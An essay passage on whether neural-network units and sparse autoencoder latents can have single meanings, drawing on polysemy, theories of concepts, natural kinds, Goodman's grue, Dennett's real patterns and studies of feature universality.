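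Chandler appeals to function to answer the objection that "tacit representation" could apply to anything that behaves regularly. Planets follow Kepler's laws, but it would be odd to say that they represent them. Chandler argues that the planets' motion has no function that depends on those laws, whereas a calculator's circuits have the function of giving correct answers. Spitzer similarly argues that tacit representations meet Dretske's two conditions, because a calculator's circuits carry information about how to do arithmetic and have the function of doing so. Training might similarly give a network's weights a function.

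A system can have tacit knowledge even if each of its units has one meaning. In Cummins's version of the chess program, an analyst might find one unit for a piece's value and another for the aggressiveness of a move, and both could pass any reasonable test of monosemanticity. Neither label mentions bringing the queen out early. To predict that behavior, the analyst would have to work out how the two preferences interact in the opening.

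## Whether human concepts would pass the test

Analysts nearly always describe a unit's meaning in words, and most common words have several meanings. English speakers draw a line, read a line and wait in a line. If people reason well with words like these, it may be unreasonable to require each unit of a network to have only one meaning. This conclusion depends on the kind of multiple meanings words have, and on whether words are a good guide to the concepts behind them.

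### Ambiguity, generality and vagueness

Linguists distinguish several ways one word can apply to different things. "Bank" is a homonym, with two unrelated meanings. "Book" is polysemous, because its meanings, a physical object and a text, are related. "Aunt" is general, because it has a single meaning that covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister. "Bald" is vague, because it has one meaning but many borderline cases.

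The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) collects tests for whether a word has several meanings or one general meaning. One test applies the word once to two different things. "The colours and the feathers are light" sounds like a joke, because "light" would have to mean "pale" and "not heavy" at once. Another test is whether the word can be both affirmed and denied of the same thing without contradiction. "That bank isn't a bank" can be true, but "she is an aunt but she isn't an aunt" cannot. Aristotle's test asks for one definition that covers every use. It has to exclude definitions like "financial institution or riverside", for the same reason that "Tuesday or red" is a suspicious description of a unit. The philosopher Saul Kripke suggested checking whether other languages have separate words for the supposed meanings. This test can mislead, because Croatian has different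 words for a father's brother and a mother's brother, yet "uncle" isn't ambiguous in English.

A "dog" unit resembles the word "uncle" because it leaves a detail open, in this case the breed. One could replace it with ten breed units, but that doesn't give it ten meanings. So a unit can have a single meaning in the linguists' sense without the indivisibility that Leask and colleagues required of canonical units. The granularity argument therefore gives no reason to call broad units polysemantic. A "bald" unit that fired at half strength on thinning hair would be vague, but it could still have one meaning.

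The tests conflict mainly over polysemy, which Liu (2025), in *Polysemy and Philosophy*, calls difficult to define precisely. Falkum and Vicente note in *Polysemy* that "Arthur and his driving license expired yesterday" sounds odd, but "Lunch was delicious but took forever" is fine, even though "delicious" describes the food and "took forever" describes the event. Small changes in wording can also change a result. It sounds odd to call a dissertation "thought provoking and yellowed with age", but much less odd to call it "still thought provoking although yellowed with age". "Dog" can mean any dog or only a male one, and the contradiction test has trouble separating these meanings because every male dog is a dog.

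Theorists can also agree about every use of a word but disagree about how many meanings it has. Falkum and Vicente describe a dispute about "keep", as in keeping the money, keeping the car in the garage and keeping the crowd happy. The linguist Ray Jackendoff argued that the verb has different meanings in these phrases. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that it always means "keep" and that the surrounding words supply the difference. The same question arose about Smith's noun-number latents, but interventions could settle it in that case.

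### How people store related senses

Several experiments that Falkum and Vicente review suggest that people don't choose between the two senses of "book" the way they choose between the two meanings of "bank", as they should if they stored the two senses separately. Related senses tend to activate each other, whereas unrelated meanings compete, and people respond faster to words with many related senses. In an eye-tracking study by Steven Frisson, readers who saw "book" with no earlier clue to its sense had no more trouble when the sentence needed the rarer sense ("bound") than when it needed the common one ("scary"). They slowed down when a sentence switched from one sense to the other. Frisson concludes that readers begin with an underspecified meaning and narrow it down if the context requires it.

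Other results are evidence that people store a word's senses separately. People took longer to judge whether "shredded paper" made sense after reading "daily paper" than after reading a phrase in which "paper" also meant the material. Falkum and Vicente suggest that how senses are stored may differ from word to word.

Theories of a shared representation also disagree about what it contains. Robyn Carston proposes a minimal representation that only limits which concepts a word can express. A network built this way might have one "book" unit that was active in every use of the word, with other units supplying the rest of the meaning. James Pustejovsky proposes a rich entry for "book" that has "physical object" and "information" as parts. The closest equivalent in a network would be a small group of directions, like the blocks that Fel and colleagues used. An SAE that allowed only single directions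 would split up this group.

### What theories of concepts imply for a unit

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what a concept is, and their theories create very different expectations of a unit that stands for one.

On the oldest theory, a concept is a definition. A "bachelor" unit would fire on all unmarried men and nothing else, so it would clearly have one meaning. But that meaning would have parts, so an analyst who wanted indivisible units would have to divide it into "unmarried" and "man", and then divide those into whatever primitives they are made of.

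Few everyday concepts have turned out to have good definitions. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave the example of "game". Board games, ball games and children's singing games share no single feature that makes them games, but they resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. A unit that responded to games would fail any test that required one common property. It would still differ from the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and car fronts, because no chain of similar cases connects cat faces to car fronts.

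In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch found that people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Prototype theories explain this by treating a concept as a summary of typical features, which things can match to different degrees. On this view, a "bird" unit should fire strongly on robins, more weakly on penguins and perhaps slightly on bats. Weak responses to borderline cases would then not be evidence of a second meaning. But graded typicality doesn't explain the several unrelated clusters of triggers that Shabalin and Piotrowski found at the lower activations of neurons.

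Exemplar theories hold that people remember individual dogs, rather than a summary of what dogs are like, and classify a new animal by its similarity to the ones they remember. A network that worked this way could recognise dogs without having a "dog" unit. Each unit might stand for one remembered animal, and the network would generalise by comparing new animals with those.

According to theory-based views, explanatory knowledge holds a concept together. Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had altered to look and smell like a skunk, and older children tended to say it was still a raccoon. A unit that classified animals this way would respond to their origins rather than their appearance. It could have one meaning, but an analyst would have to understand the theory to recognize it, as in the entropy case.

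People also invent concepts when they need them. Lawrence Barsalou's best-known example is "things to take from one's home during a fire", which covers children, pets and photo albums. A network could construct such concepts from other units when a prompt requires them, so it need not have a stored unit for each one.

Fodor's theory suits the search for monosemantic units best. He argued that most concepts expressed by single words have no parts, and that the concept "dog" means dogs because of a lawful connection between dogs and a mental symbol. The symbol can be indivisible even though dogs come in breeds, because it doesn't need a separate part for each breed.

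Fodor then had to explain errors. If a fox at dusk also triggers the symbol for dogs, why doesn't the symbol mean "dog or fox at dusk"? He answered that foxes trigger it only because dogs do. Breaking the connection with dogs would also break the one with foxes, but breaking the one with foxes would leave the one with dogs intact. The cat-and-car neuron would probably fail this test, since its responses to cat faces and car fronts don't seem to depend on each other. So even the theory most favourable to single meanings gives no reason to treat one response as the neuron's real meaning and the other as an error.

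### The basic level

Concepts nest inside broader concepts, but people don't treat all the levels alike. In 1976, Rosch and colleagues compared categories at three levels, such as furniture, chairs and kitchen chairs. People listed few attributes for furniture, many more for chairs, and only slightly more for kitchen chairs than for chairs. The movements people make when using the objects showed the same pattern. The outlines of different chairs also overlapped much more than those of different pieces of furniture.

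People were fastest to confirm that a picture showed a chair, slower for both "furniture" and "kitchen chair", and usually said "chair" when naming it freely. Rosch and colleagues called this middle level the basic level. Children could sort pictures at the basic level by age three, well before they could reliably sort at the broader one. These findings are the best evidence that humans have a preferred level of generality, because so many different measures favor the same level.

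The basic categories for the American participants were "tree" and "fish", not more specific kinds such as maple and trout, as the researchers had first expected. Experience seems to affect which level is basic. In 1991, James Tanaka and Marjorie Taylor tested dog experts and bird experts. Within their own field, the experts listed about as many new attributes for specific kinds as for "dog" or "bird", and recognised the specific kinds just as quickly. Outside their field, they showed the usual advantage for the basic level.

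Rosch explained the basic level by how well attributes predict a category. This can't be the whole explanation, because anything with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird, so the broadest category would always win. James Corter and Mark Gluck proposed a better measure in 1992, called category utility:

$$U(c) = P(c) \sum_k \left[ P(f_k \mid c)^2 - P(f_k)^2 \right]$$

Here $P(c)$ is how often category $c$ applies, and the $f_k$ are attributes. The sum measures how much better one can guess something's attributes after learning its category.

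Suppose poodles, greyhounds, robins and eagles are equally common. Dogs have two attributes that birds lack, birds have two that dogs lack, and each of the four kinds has $n$ attributes of its own. "Animal" then has a utility of zero, because it applies to everything and so tells us nothing. The other values are

$$U(\text{dog}) = 0.5 + 0.125n, \qquad U(\text{poodle}) = 0.25 + 0.1875n$$

With one attribute per kind, "dog" is better, at 0.63 against 0.44. The two are equal at four attributes, and "poodle" is better above that. Someone who learns more about each breed can therefore come to prefer finer categories even though the dogs haven't changed.

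This suggests that a preferred grain can be real and measurable without being the same for everyone. A network trained on far more text or images than any person sees might have a finer basic level than we do, and that level could vary between subjects. People also name a penguin as a penguin faster than as a bird but still know it is a bird, whereas an SAE's "bird" latent might fail to fire on penguins because of absorption. The human evidence therefore fits a dictionary with several levels, like the ones Peng and colleagues found, better than one with a single level.

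### Testing SAEs on words with several senses

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested whether SAE latents separate the senses of a word. They used 1,112 pairs of sentences. The two sentences in each pair shared a word, which had the same meaning in half the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For each pair, they checked whether the same latent responded most strongly to the word in both sentences. Ideally, this would happen in every pair with the same meaning and in none of the others.

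| Model with a public SAE | Same top latent, same meaning | Same top latent, different meanings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | 62% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | 68% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | 70% | 52% |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 percent, so for Pythia and Gemma the strongest latent revealed almost nothing about which sense the word had. When Minegishi and colleagues trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 Small, accuracy rose with dictionary size up to about 49,000 latents, then levelled off. From about the sixth of the model's twelve layers onwards, different senses also became easier to separate, as one would expect if the model gradually uses context to settle what a word means.

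These scores are weak evidence that the latents are polysemantic. A latent that detects the word "space" itself might respond most strongly in every context and still have a single meaning, like the possible "bank" detector that Ait Hou and Hwa discussed. Other latents could then represent which sense is meant. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest latent may reflect something other than the word's meaning.

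A latent can also pass for the wrong reason. One pair used "ball" for a dance and for an object rolling into a pocket. A different latent came first for each meaning, which counts as a success. But the latent for the dance mainly promoted the tokens "oons" and "istics", which complete "balloons" and "ballistics", so it seems to have responded to how the word begins.

The test also depends on a choice about how finely to divide word meanings. It counts outer space and the space between a man's teeth as different meanings of "space", but the space between his teeth and an open space in the jungle as the same meaning. The test items mix related senses like these with homonyms like "ball". If human readers start from one representation for related senses, it isn't obvious that a good dictionary should separate them. A test using only homonyms would be easier to interpret.

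### Matching units to expert primitives

Hu and colleagues matched 2,135 of HowNet's expert-defined components of meaning against units from every layer of three language models. They treated each component as the set of words it applies to, and each unit as the set of words that activate it.

Only about 1 percent of the components corresponded almost completely to one unit. The best single unit for a component had an average F1 score between 0.31 and 0.35, depending on the model. On average, 62 to 69 percent of the words that activated this unit belonged to the component, but the unit covered only about a quarter of the component's words. Combining an average of 54 to 62 units per component raised the F1 score to between 0.78 and 0.82. Some components needed far fewer, such as Malawi, where two units covered all eight entries and also "Kwacha", the country's currency, which HowNet had left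 out.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the units are finer semantic components, which combine to form human concepts. However, they combine the units by union, so a word counts as an instance of a concept if any of the units fires on it. The 40 units for "morning" in one model therefore work like a list of groups of morning words. In HowNet, by contrast, several components apply to one word at once, as "blue" and "square" both apply to a blue square. The result looks more like feature splitting than like building complex meanings from simple ones.

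The set-up also made narrow units likely. Each SAE had between 143,000 and 147,000 latents but was trained on activations for only about 123,000 words, so every word could have had its own latent. The search could then select up to 800 units per component from millions across all the layers. This search might fit many arbitrary sets of words well. Hu and colleagues found that combinations spanning more layers didn't score higher, but repeating the search with random sets of words would be a more direct control. The comparison shows that these units are narrower than the experts' components, but this is only weak evidence about how fine-grained the models' own units are.

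### Words as a model for internal variables

Human polysemy is a good reason not to require every unit to have a sharply defined, indivisible meaning. People explain things to each other with words like "book" and "keep" and rarely get confused. An analyst could presumably also work with units that have several uses, provided the uses were related and the context made clear which one applied.

The comparison with human concepts is a much weaker reason to accept units with unrelated meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this example of a bad argument: Babe Ruth owned a bat, bats have wings, so Babe Ruth owned something with wings. Nobody who knows both meanings of "bat" would accept it, because they have a separate concept for each. According to the same encyclopedia, the medieval philosopher William of Ockham similarly allowed that sentences in a language of thought could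 be ambiguous, but not its individual terms.

Training also pushes a network to represent the two kinds of bat differently. If the network used the same activations for both, it would predict words about wings in baseball stories, and training would penalise those errors. The two representations could still share a neuron through superposition, just as the two kinds of bat share a word. Homonyms are therefore a better analogy for neurons than for the features those neurons help represent.

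A unit shared by related senses of a word may do no harm. A network could use one "book" unit to predict words like "author" and "shelf", and use other units to determine whether the next sentence should be about the book's plot or its weight. The unit would then be general in the way that "aunt" is. An analyst who labelled it "book" might still suspect that it had two meanings, but only the label would be ambiguous.

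## Natural kinds as a model for network features

People's preferred categories depend partly on what they know and need, so human concepts can't determine how to divide a network. Some classifications seem to depend much less on people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives the example that an atom with 17 protons is chlorine and one with 18 is argon, with nothing in between. Philosophers call groupings that follow such divisions natural kinds. The traditional image comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates says that a good classifier cuts things at their joints instead of hacking through them like a clumsy butcher.

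Williams and colleagues note that interpretability researchers have borrowed this image and speak of "carving neural networks at their joints". If networks have joints, the granularity argument is much weaker, because the network would limit where to cut even though the concepts don't. Networks could have joints even though people build them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* includes synthetic elements made in laboratories among the candidates for natural kinds.

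### Joints in the world and joints in the network

The metaphor of joints, or natural divisions, covers two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the world has joints that networks learn to recognise. The second is that a trained network itself has joints, as a watch does.

Some latents in small language models seem to carry a noun's number. Grammatical number doesn't follow a division in nature, since English treats one pair of scissors as plural and a roomful of furniture as singular. But if a model uses one singular-or-plural variable to choose all its verb and pronoun forms, that variable marks a real division in the network. The unit for "parking is illegal here" is similar, because it tracks a boundary that a town council drew.

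Conversely, suppose a network identifies metals by comparing each sample with thousands of stored samples. Its answers could separate gold from everything else, which is a natural division, even if no part of the network stands for gold.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect the two claims. They equate structure with compressibility. For example, one can store a pendulum's equation and starting conditions instead of a long list of its positions. On their account, the world has such structure, training data inherit it, and a network generalises to new inputs to the extent that it learns this structure. They conclude that a network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, and they argue that this explanation is unique. They consider an analyst's explanation faithful to the implicit one if its intermediate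 activations closely match the network's at every layer.

This is a good reason to expect some structure in any network that generalises, but the network need not have a separate part for each regularity in the world. Matching the activations also doesn't determine how to divide them. If Smith's colours and shapes are always at full strength, six separate latents and nine composed ones produce identical activations, so both dictionaries are equally faithful by this definition.

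*An Ontology of Representations* argues that networks learn the statistical signature of the world at a human scale, rather than an objective set of divisions in it. On that view, a language model's "dog" unit would reflect regularities in what people write about dogs, which need not match any biological division. The unit could still correspond to a real division within the network, which is what an analyst needs to follow the computation. Divisions in the world matter mainly because they make the analyst more likely to recognise what the units represent.

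### Green, grue and the choice of directions

Every emerald examined so far supports the claim that emeralds are green. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that it equally supports the claim that emeralds are "grue", where "grue" means green before some future date and blue afterwards. Goodman called predicates like "green" projectible, meaning that observed cases support predictions about new ones. The date makes "grue" look artificial, but "green" also needs a date if it is defined in terms of "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" means blue before that date and green afterwards.

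Directions in activation space have the same symmetry. If a network has directions for "cat" and "car", an analyst can define "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" from them. The analyst can also start with the sum and the difference, and get "cat" by adding them and halving the result. Elhage and colleagues wanted a definition of a feature that excluded "cat plus car". Goodman's puzzle suggests that the form of a definition won't be enough to exclude it.

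Goodman concluded that we favour "green" over "grue" only because "green" is entrenched in our practices, which may be a historical accident. A network's later weights give a better basis for choosing features than analysts' habits, because they respond to some directions and not others. If those weights respond to cats and cars separately, "cat" and "car" describe the computation more simply than their sum and difference do.

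A "dog" latent would meet Goodman's standard if its behaviour on some texts about dogs supported predictions about its behaviour on others, including its effect on the output. Absorption can make a label fail this standard. Someone who had seen the "starts with S" latent fire on many words that start with S would wrongly expect it to fire on "short", and the corrected label, "starts with S, except 'short'", looks a lot like "grue". Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* raises a related problem with the label "deception", which implies that a model has a concept of deception. The evidence may show only that a direction activates on texts people have labelled deceptive.

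W. V. Quine responded to Goodman by appealing to evolution. Green things strike us as alike because noticing such similarities helped our ancestors survive, which gives us some reason to trust our sense of what to generalise. Training also favours sensitivity to useful similarities, but it need not favour the same properties as evolution.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) applies this debate to images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Adding a faint pattern to a photo of a panda, for instance, led one network to label it a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence. Buckner discusses 2019 experiments in which networks trained only on altered images still classified ordinary ones well. When the researchers removed such patterns from the training images, networks became harder to fool but less accurate. The patterns therefore help with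 prediction, although people can't recognise them.

Buckner asks which of these patterns are real properties of things in the world and which are artefacts, like lens flare in a photo. Lens flare can also help with prediction, since it shows where the sun is, but it isn't part of the scene. HLRS's *The strangest error* replies that a theory that could predict such artefacts would amount to a general justification of induction, which Goodman's riddle may rule out. This seems too pessimistic, because researchers can check whether a pattern disappears when they change the network's design, just as a photographer can identify lens flare by changing the lens. If a "dog" latent turned out to respond to an artefact, it would not mark a real division in the world, but it could still mark one in the network.

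### Essences, clusters and natural properties

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that natural kinds can have hidden essences. Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is made of a different compound, XYZ. Intuitively, this liquid isn't water, because water has to be made of H₂O. The essence of a species may instead be historical, in which case a doglike animal that evolved independently on another planet would not be a dog.

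To represent dogs as a kind of this sort, a "dog" latent would have to follow ancestry instead of appearance. It should fire on a story about a dog that everyone mistakes for a sheep, but not on one about a convincing robot. The latent itself might also have an essence, such as a common mechanism in the weights that explains all its triggers. Jade looks like one mineral but is two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Similarly, a latent might fire on all dogs but depend on two unrelated mechanisms, one for pets and one for working dogs. However, requiring a common mechanism seems too strict, since it would rule out the parking unit.

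Richard Boyd's account is less demanding. It treats a kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No property has to be essential, and the boundaries can be vague. Dogs tend to bark and have four legs because they inherit these traits from a shared gene pool, but a three-legged dog that never barks is still a dog.

A "dog" latent would be a kind in Boyd's sense if its triggers, effects and relations to other latents formed a stable cluster maintained by a mechanism. Training could be that mechanism. If the corresponding direction stopped responding to poodles, predictions about poodles would get worse, and further training would tend to restore the response. Researchers could test this by damaging the direction, continuing to train the network and checking whether the same cluster returned. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) applies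 Boyd's account to AI systems' abilities, such as reasoning and memory, rather than to their internal units.

Boyd's account probably suits network features best, because it tolerates weak activations and borderline cases. It allows kinds at more than one grain, since interbreeding keeps the traits of dogs together and breeders do the same for greyhounds. It still excludes groupings such as dogs whose names start with R, which have nothing further in common that a mechanism could maintain. Carl Craver objects that scientists still rely on convention to decide where one mechanism ends and the next begins. Analysts would face the same problem in deciding which weights belong to a latent's mechanism.

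David Lewis distinguished natural properties, which make the things that share them genuinely alike, from the vast number of arbitrary ones. Any collection of things shares some property. Dogs and Tuesdays, for example, share the property of being a dog or a Tuesday. Naturalness comes in degrees, and Lewis suggested that a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties, such as mass and charge. "Dog" would need an enormously long definition, and "dog or Tuesday" an even longer one. Lewis also denied that properties become natural because minds represent them, so on his view a "dog" latent in a network couldn't make dogs a natural class.

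To look for natural divisions in a network, one could treat activations and weights as the basic properties, in place of mass and charge. A property that an analyst can read from one direction would then be more natural, for that network, than one that requires a complicated calculation over thousands of neurons. Millhouse (2021) proposes a similar measure for patterns in general, under which a system instantiates a pattern well if a short program can interpret the system as having that pattern.

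Many features may be natural properties without being kinds. John Stuart Mill remarked that white things don't form a natural kind, although they share a colour, and the same could be true of whatever activates a latent for "white" or "plural". Chalmers (2025) says in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that some SAE units may correspond to propositions, to attitudes such as goals, or to properties of the system itself.

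These accounts don't require every natural unit to be indivisible. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as units that analysts can't disentangle into simpler factors, and compares them to the cells of an organism. But biologists treat cells as natural units even though cells have parts, such as nuclei and membranes. A network could therefore have natural units even if it had no canonical units in the sense of Leask and colleagues.

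### More than one set of joints

John Dupré's "promiscuous realism" holds that the world has countless real divisions that cut across one another, and that our interests determine which ones we use. He disagrees with philosophers who expect natural kinds to form a hierarchy, in which two kinds overlap only if one contains the other. Biologists, for instance, can define species by interbreeding or by common descent. Organisms that reproduce asexually have ancestors but don't interbreed, so they form species only under the descent definition.

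The same thing could happen with a "dog" latent. Grouping dogs, wolves, cats and wildcats by ancestry puts dogs with wolves and helps to predict the animals' teeth and claws. Grouping them by domestication puts dogs with cats and helps to predict names, owners and visits to the vet. Training would reward a language model for learning both groupings, since it has to predict words like "howl" as well as words like "collar". A dictionary that allowed each latent only one parent couldn't represent both.

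The remaining option groups dogs with wildcats and wolves with cats, a division that seems to predict nothing useful. Realists can therefore reply that pluralism doesn't make classification arbitrary, because our interests select among real divisions without creating them. A network trained on a task that depended on the odd division might have a real division there, even though the world has none.

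Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions by their usefulness. On Dupré's view, a decomposition can be useful because it matches one of several real structures. Such a match would explain why some decompositions support successful interventions and others don't, which the analyst's purposes alone would not explain.

Anjan Chakravartty doubts that such liberal views are still realist and argues that they amount to conventionalism, the view that people draw all the boundaries between kinds. Ian Hacking would drop the term "natural kind" because philosophers use it in too many ways. Analysts could still ask, without the term, which divisions of a network support predictions and interventions.

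### Real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, takes a middle position between treating patterns as things that exist independently of any description and treating them as inventions of the observer. A pattern is real, in his view, if some description of the data that uses it is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a picture of 900 dots in which black and white bars alternate, with some dots changed at random. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. One can instead state the rule for the bars and list the exceptions. If a fraction $n$ of the dots are exceptions, an efficient code for them takes about

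$$900\,\left[-n \log_2 n - (1-n)\log_2(1-n)\right]$$

bits. This is 422 bits for 10 percent noise and 730 for 25 percent. At 50 percent it reaches 900, and nothing remains of the pattern.

Several patterns can be real in the same data. Dennett imagines that Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise. Suppose Jones is wrong about 25 percent of the dots and Brown about 5 percent. Brown's exceptions take only 258 bits, but if the more complicated rule takes 550, the full description is 808 bits long. Jones's description is shorter, at little more than 730 bits, but both are under 900. Both patterns are therefore real, and both would help someone bet on the next dots. A "dog" latent and a set of breed latents could be related in the same way.

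A method of analysis can also make a pattern look sharper than the process behind it. Dennett starts with black dots scattered smoothly around five evenly spaced lines. He then repeatedly picks three dots in a column and gives them all the majority's colour, which produces bars with sharp edges. An SAE that divides a continuous range of curve angles into separate latents may have a similar effect. Dennett thinks it can be reasonable to use the simpler description anyway. That may be enough for predicting activations, but an analyst looking for natural divisions in the network needs to know whether the method created the boundaries between latents.

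Dennett's criterion is also too permissive to define monosemanticity. Learning that a text mentions a dog or a Tuesday narrows down the activations somewhat, so even a unit for "dog or Tuesday" could help shorten the bit-by-bit list. James Ladyman and Don Ross added a stricter condition, roughly that a pattern isn't real if a more economical one predicts the same things. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, objects that this allows at most one real pattern per dataset. Sea level measurements, for example, contain several patterns: a bulge from the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys from uneven gravity, and local variations from tides and winds.

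McAllister goes further and argues that every pattern is real. One can write any dataset as any pattern plus a remainder, and something in the world must have caused each part. Which pattern compresses the data best depends on the remainder, which may be unrelated to the pattern's cause. Description length has the same weakness when used to test a network's units, as the "blue square" latent showed.

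If every pattern is real, calling a feature real doesn't help anyone choose between dictionaries. But McAllister assumes that patterns in data are our only evidence of what produces them. People analyzing a network also know its weights and can change any activation. If changing one component of the activations never affects anything later in the network, on any input, that component plays no part in the computation. Since effects vary in size, they would still have to decide how large an effect matters, and McAllister argues that a threshold chosen by people can't determine what is real.

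Dennett allows that two descriptions may make conflicting predictions when no deeper fact makes one of them right. For example, two people might interpret a machine as running different programs and disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Analysts could similarly disagree about whether it is an error that the S latent doesn't fire on "short", but in that case interventions on the model revealed a deeper fact than the record of when the latent fires.

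## Whether networks and analyses agree on the same units

An intervention can show that a network uses a unit, but not that another analyst would have divided the network the same way. If a network has natural units, meaning parts that don't depend on who analyses it or how, then analysts working separately should find the same ones. They should also find them again when they change the method or the random seed that sets a training run's starting weights.

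Agreement is evidence of natural units because separate analyses have little reason to make the same arbitrary choices. But analyses can also agree because they share a method or a starting point. Two SAEs could both learn a "blue square" latent, for example, only because both have a sparsity penalty that favours it. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report a real case. Other researchers had successfully matched latents between SAEs for neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using the public Gemma Scope collection. Every SAE in that collection turned out to have started from the same seed, which probably accounts for some of the success.

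Two networks could each have natural units without having the same ones, just as a clock and an hourglass both measure time but have different parts. If two networks do have the same units, that may only be because they learned from similar data.

### Curve detectors in many networks

In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim known as universality. They had found curve detectors in four image classifiers with different designs. The same four networks also had detectors for places where a coarse pattern meets a fine one, which often mark the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers hadn't expected the second kind, so their preconceptions can't explain why they found it. A few simple detectors also appeared in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet photographs.

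Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. They pointed out that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies could respond to nearly the same photographs and still differ in important ways. A convincing test would have to show that many networks form the same features, not just correlated features, and connect them with similar weights. If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, but if it mostly failed, they would have to study a few important models one by one.

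All these networks learned from photographs, which are full of curves, so shared data could explain the agreement. The networks also agree on a family of curve detectors that together cover every orientation, but two networks could both have such a family and still divide the angles at different points. The recurring unit may therefore be the whole family, like the single block for curves that Fel and colleagues found, rather than each detector.

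*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, from 2026, tested universality at the level of circuits. It trained one dictionary on two vision models at once, using a transcoder that spans several layers. For each pair of models, a few hundred shared features were typically enough to reach 89 to 98 percent of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both. This is better evidence than correlated activity because the shared features had to support correct answers in each model. But the method is designed to find shared features, and its sparsity loss may favour one feature that serves both models over two separate ones. It would be stronger evidence if two dictionaries trained separately had matching features.

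### Natural latents

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some agreement. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things but may explain them with different hidden variables. (They call any hidden variable a latent, whether or not it has anything to do with SAEs.) A variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

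- Mediation: for someone who knows the variable, observing one of the two things says nothing more about the other.
- Redundancy: either thing alone is enough to work out the variable.

Temperature is a good example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated chunks gives a very precise estimate of the temperature. Someone who already knows the temperature can learn almost nothing about the motion of the molecules in one chunk from their motion in the other.

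By the theorem, Bob's hidden variables determine Alice's variable if hers is a natural latent and his meet the mediation condition. Everything the two chunks reveal about each other has to pass through Bob's variables, including the temperature, since each chunk reveals it. Only natural latents come with this guarantee, because Bob could use the complete state of either chunk as his hidden variable. Alice's variable must therefore be computable from either chunk alone, which is the redundancy condition.

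The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side came up more often in the first. (A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit.) The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about that side.

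However, the guarantee only covers what information a model contains. If Bob stores the complete state of one chunk, he can calculate the temperature, even though no part of his model represents it. The same could be true of a neural network.

The theorem also treats two variables as equivalent if each can be calculated from the other. Suppose Alice and Bob see two photographs of the same toy, which has one of Smith's three colours and one of his three shapes. If nothing else links the photographs, the natural latent is the colour and shape together. The theorem doesn't distinguish between storing this as two variables with three values each and storing it as one variable with nine, so it doesn't determine whether a dictionary should have six separate latents or nine composed ones. If Alice and Bob instead see two small patches of the toy's surface, the natural latent is the colour alone.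 Which variables are natural depends on which observations one compares, so an analyst still has to choose the grain.

Natural latents also don't always exist. Two observations have an exact one only if they share a variable that can be fully determined from either observation, and are otherwise independent. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, as an intuition rather than as part of the theorem, that many kinds of minds will tend to use natural latents where they exist. A natural latent is the smallest variable that captures all the information one observation gives about another, so a system with limited capacity would benefit from storing it. If this intuition is right, different networks are more likely to represent the same things, but a network could still spread such a variable over many directions.

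### Units that are distinct within one dictionary

Hu and colleagues call their basic units representational atoms. These are directions with little overlap, and every activation vector is a weighted sum of at most $K$ of them. Their condition for telling units apart is an overlap below $1/(2K-1)$, which ensures that each vector has only one such sum.

This condition becomes stricter as $K$ grows. With two active atoms, the limit is 1/3, so any two directions must be at least 71 degrees apart. With 50, the limit is 1/99, or about 0.01, so any two directions must be within 0.6 degrees of perpendicular. The SAEs that Hu and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B had about 221,000 directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions. In any set that large, at least one pair must overlap by 0.02 or more, which exceeds the limit for $K = 50$.

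Hu and colleagues therefore measure how nearly a dictionary meets the condition. They set aside a fraction of the most overlapping pairs and the same fraction of the inputs with the most active units, and check whether the rest satisfy it. Their "stability" score is the largest share they can keep. Their "fidelity" score is the share of the variance in the activations that the dictionary explains. For Gemma 2 2B on text from Wikipedia, the averages over six layers were:

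| Type of SAE | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 75% | 86% |
| TopK, 50 active latents | 89% | 39% |
| TopK, 20 active latents | 80% | 85% |
| JumpReLU | 95% | 98% |
| BiJumpReLU | 97% | 99.8% |

TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest latents. In a JumpReLU SAE, a latent fires only above a learned threshold. BiJumpReLU, which Hu and colleagues introduced, adds a negative threshold, so a latent can contribute its direction with either sign. BiJumpReLU had the highest average on both scores in all eight combinations of model and dataset, two of which involved image generators.

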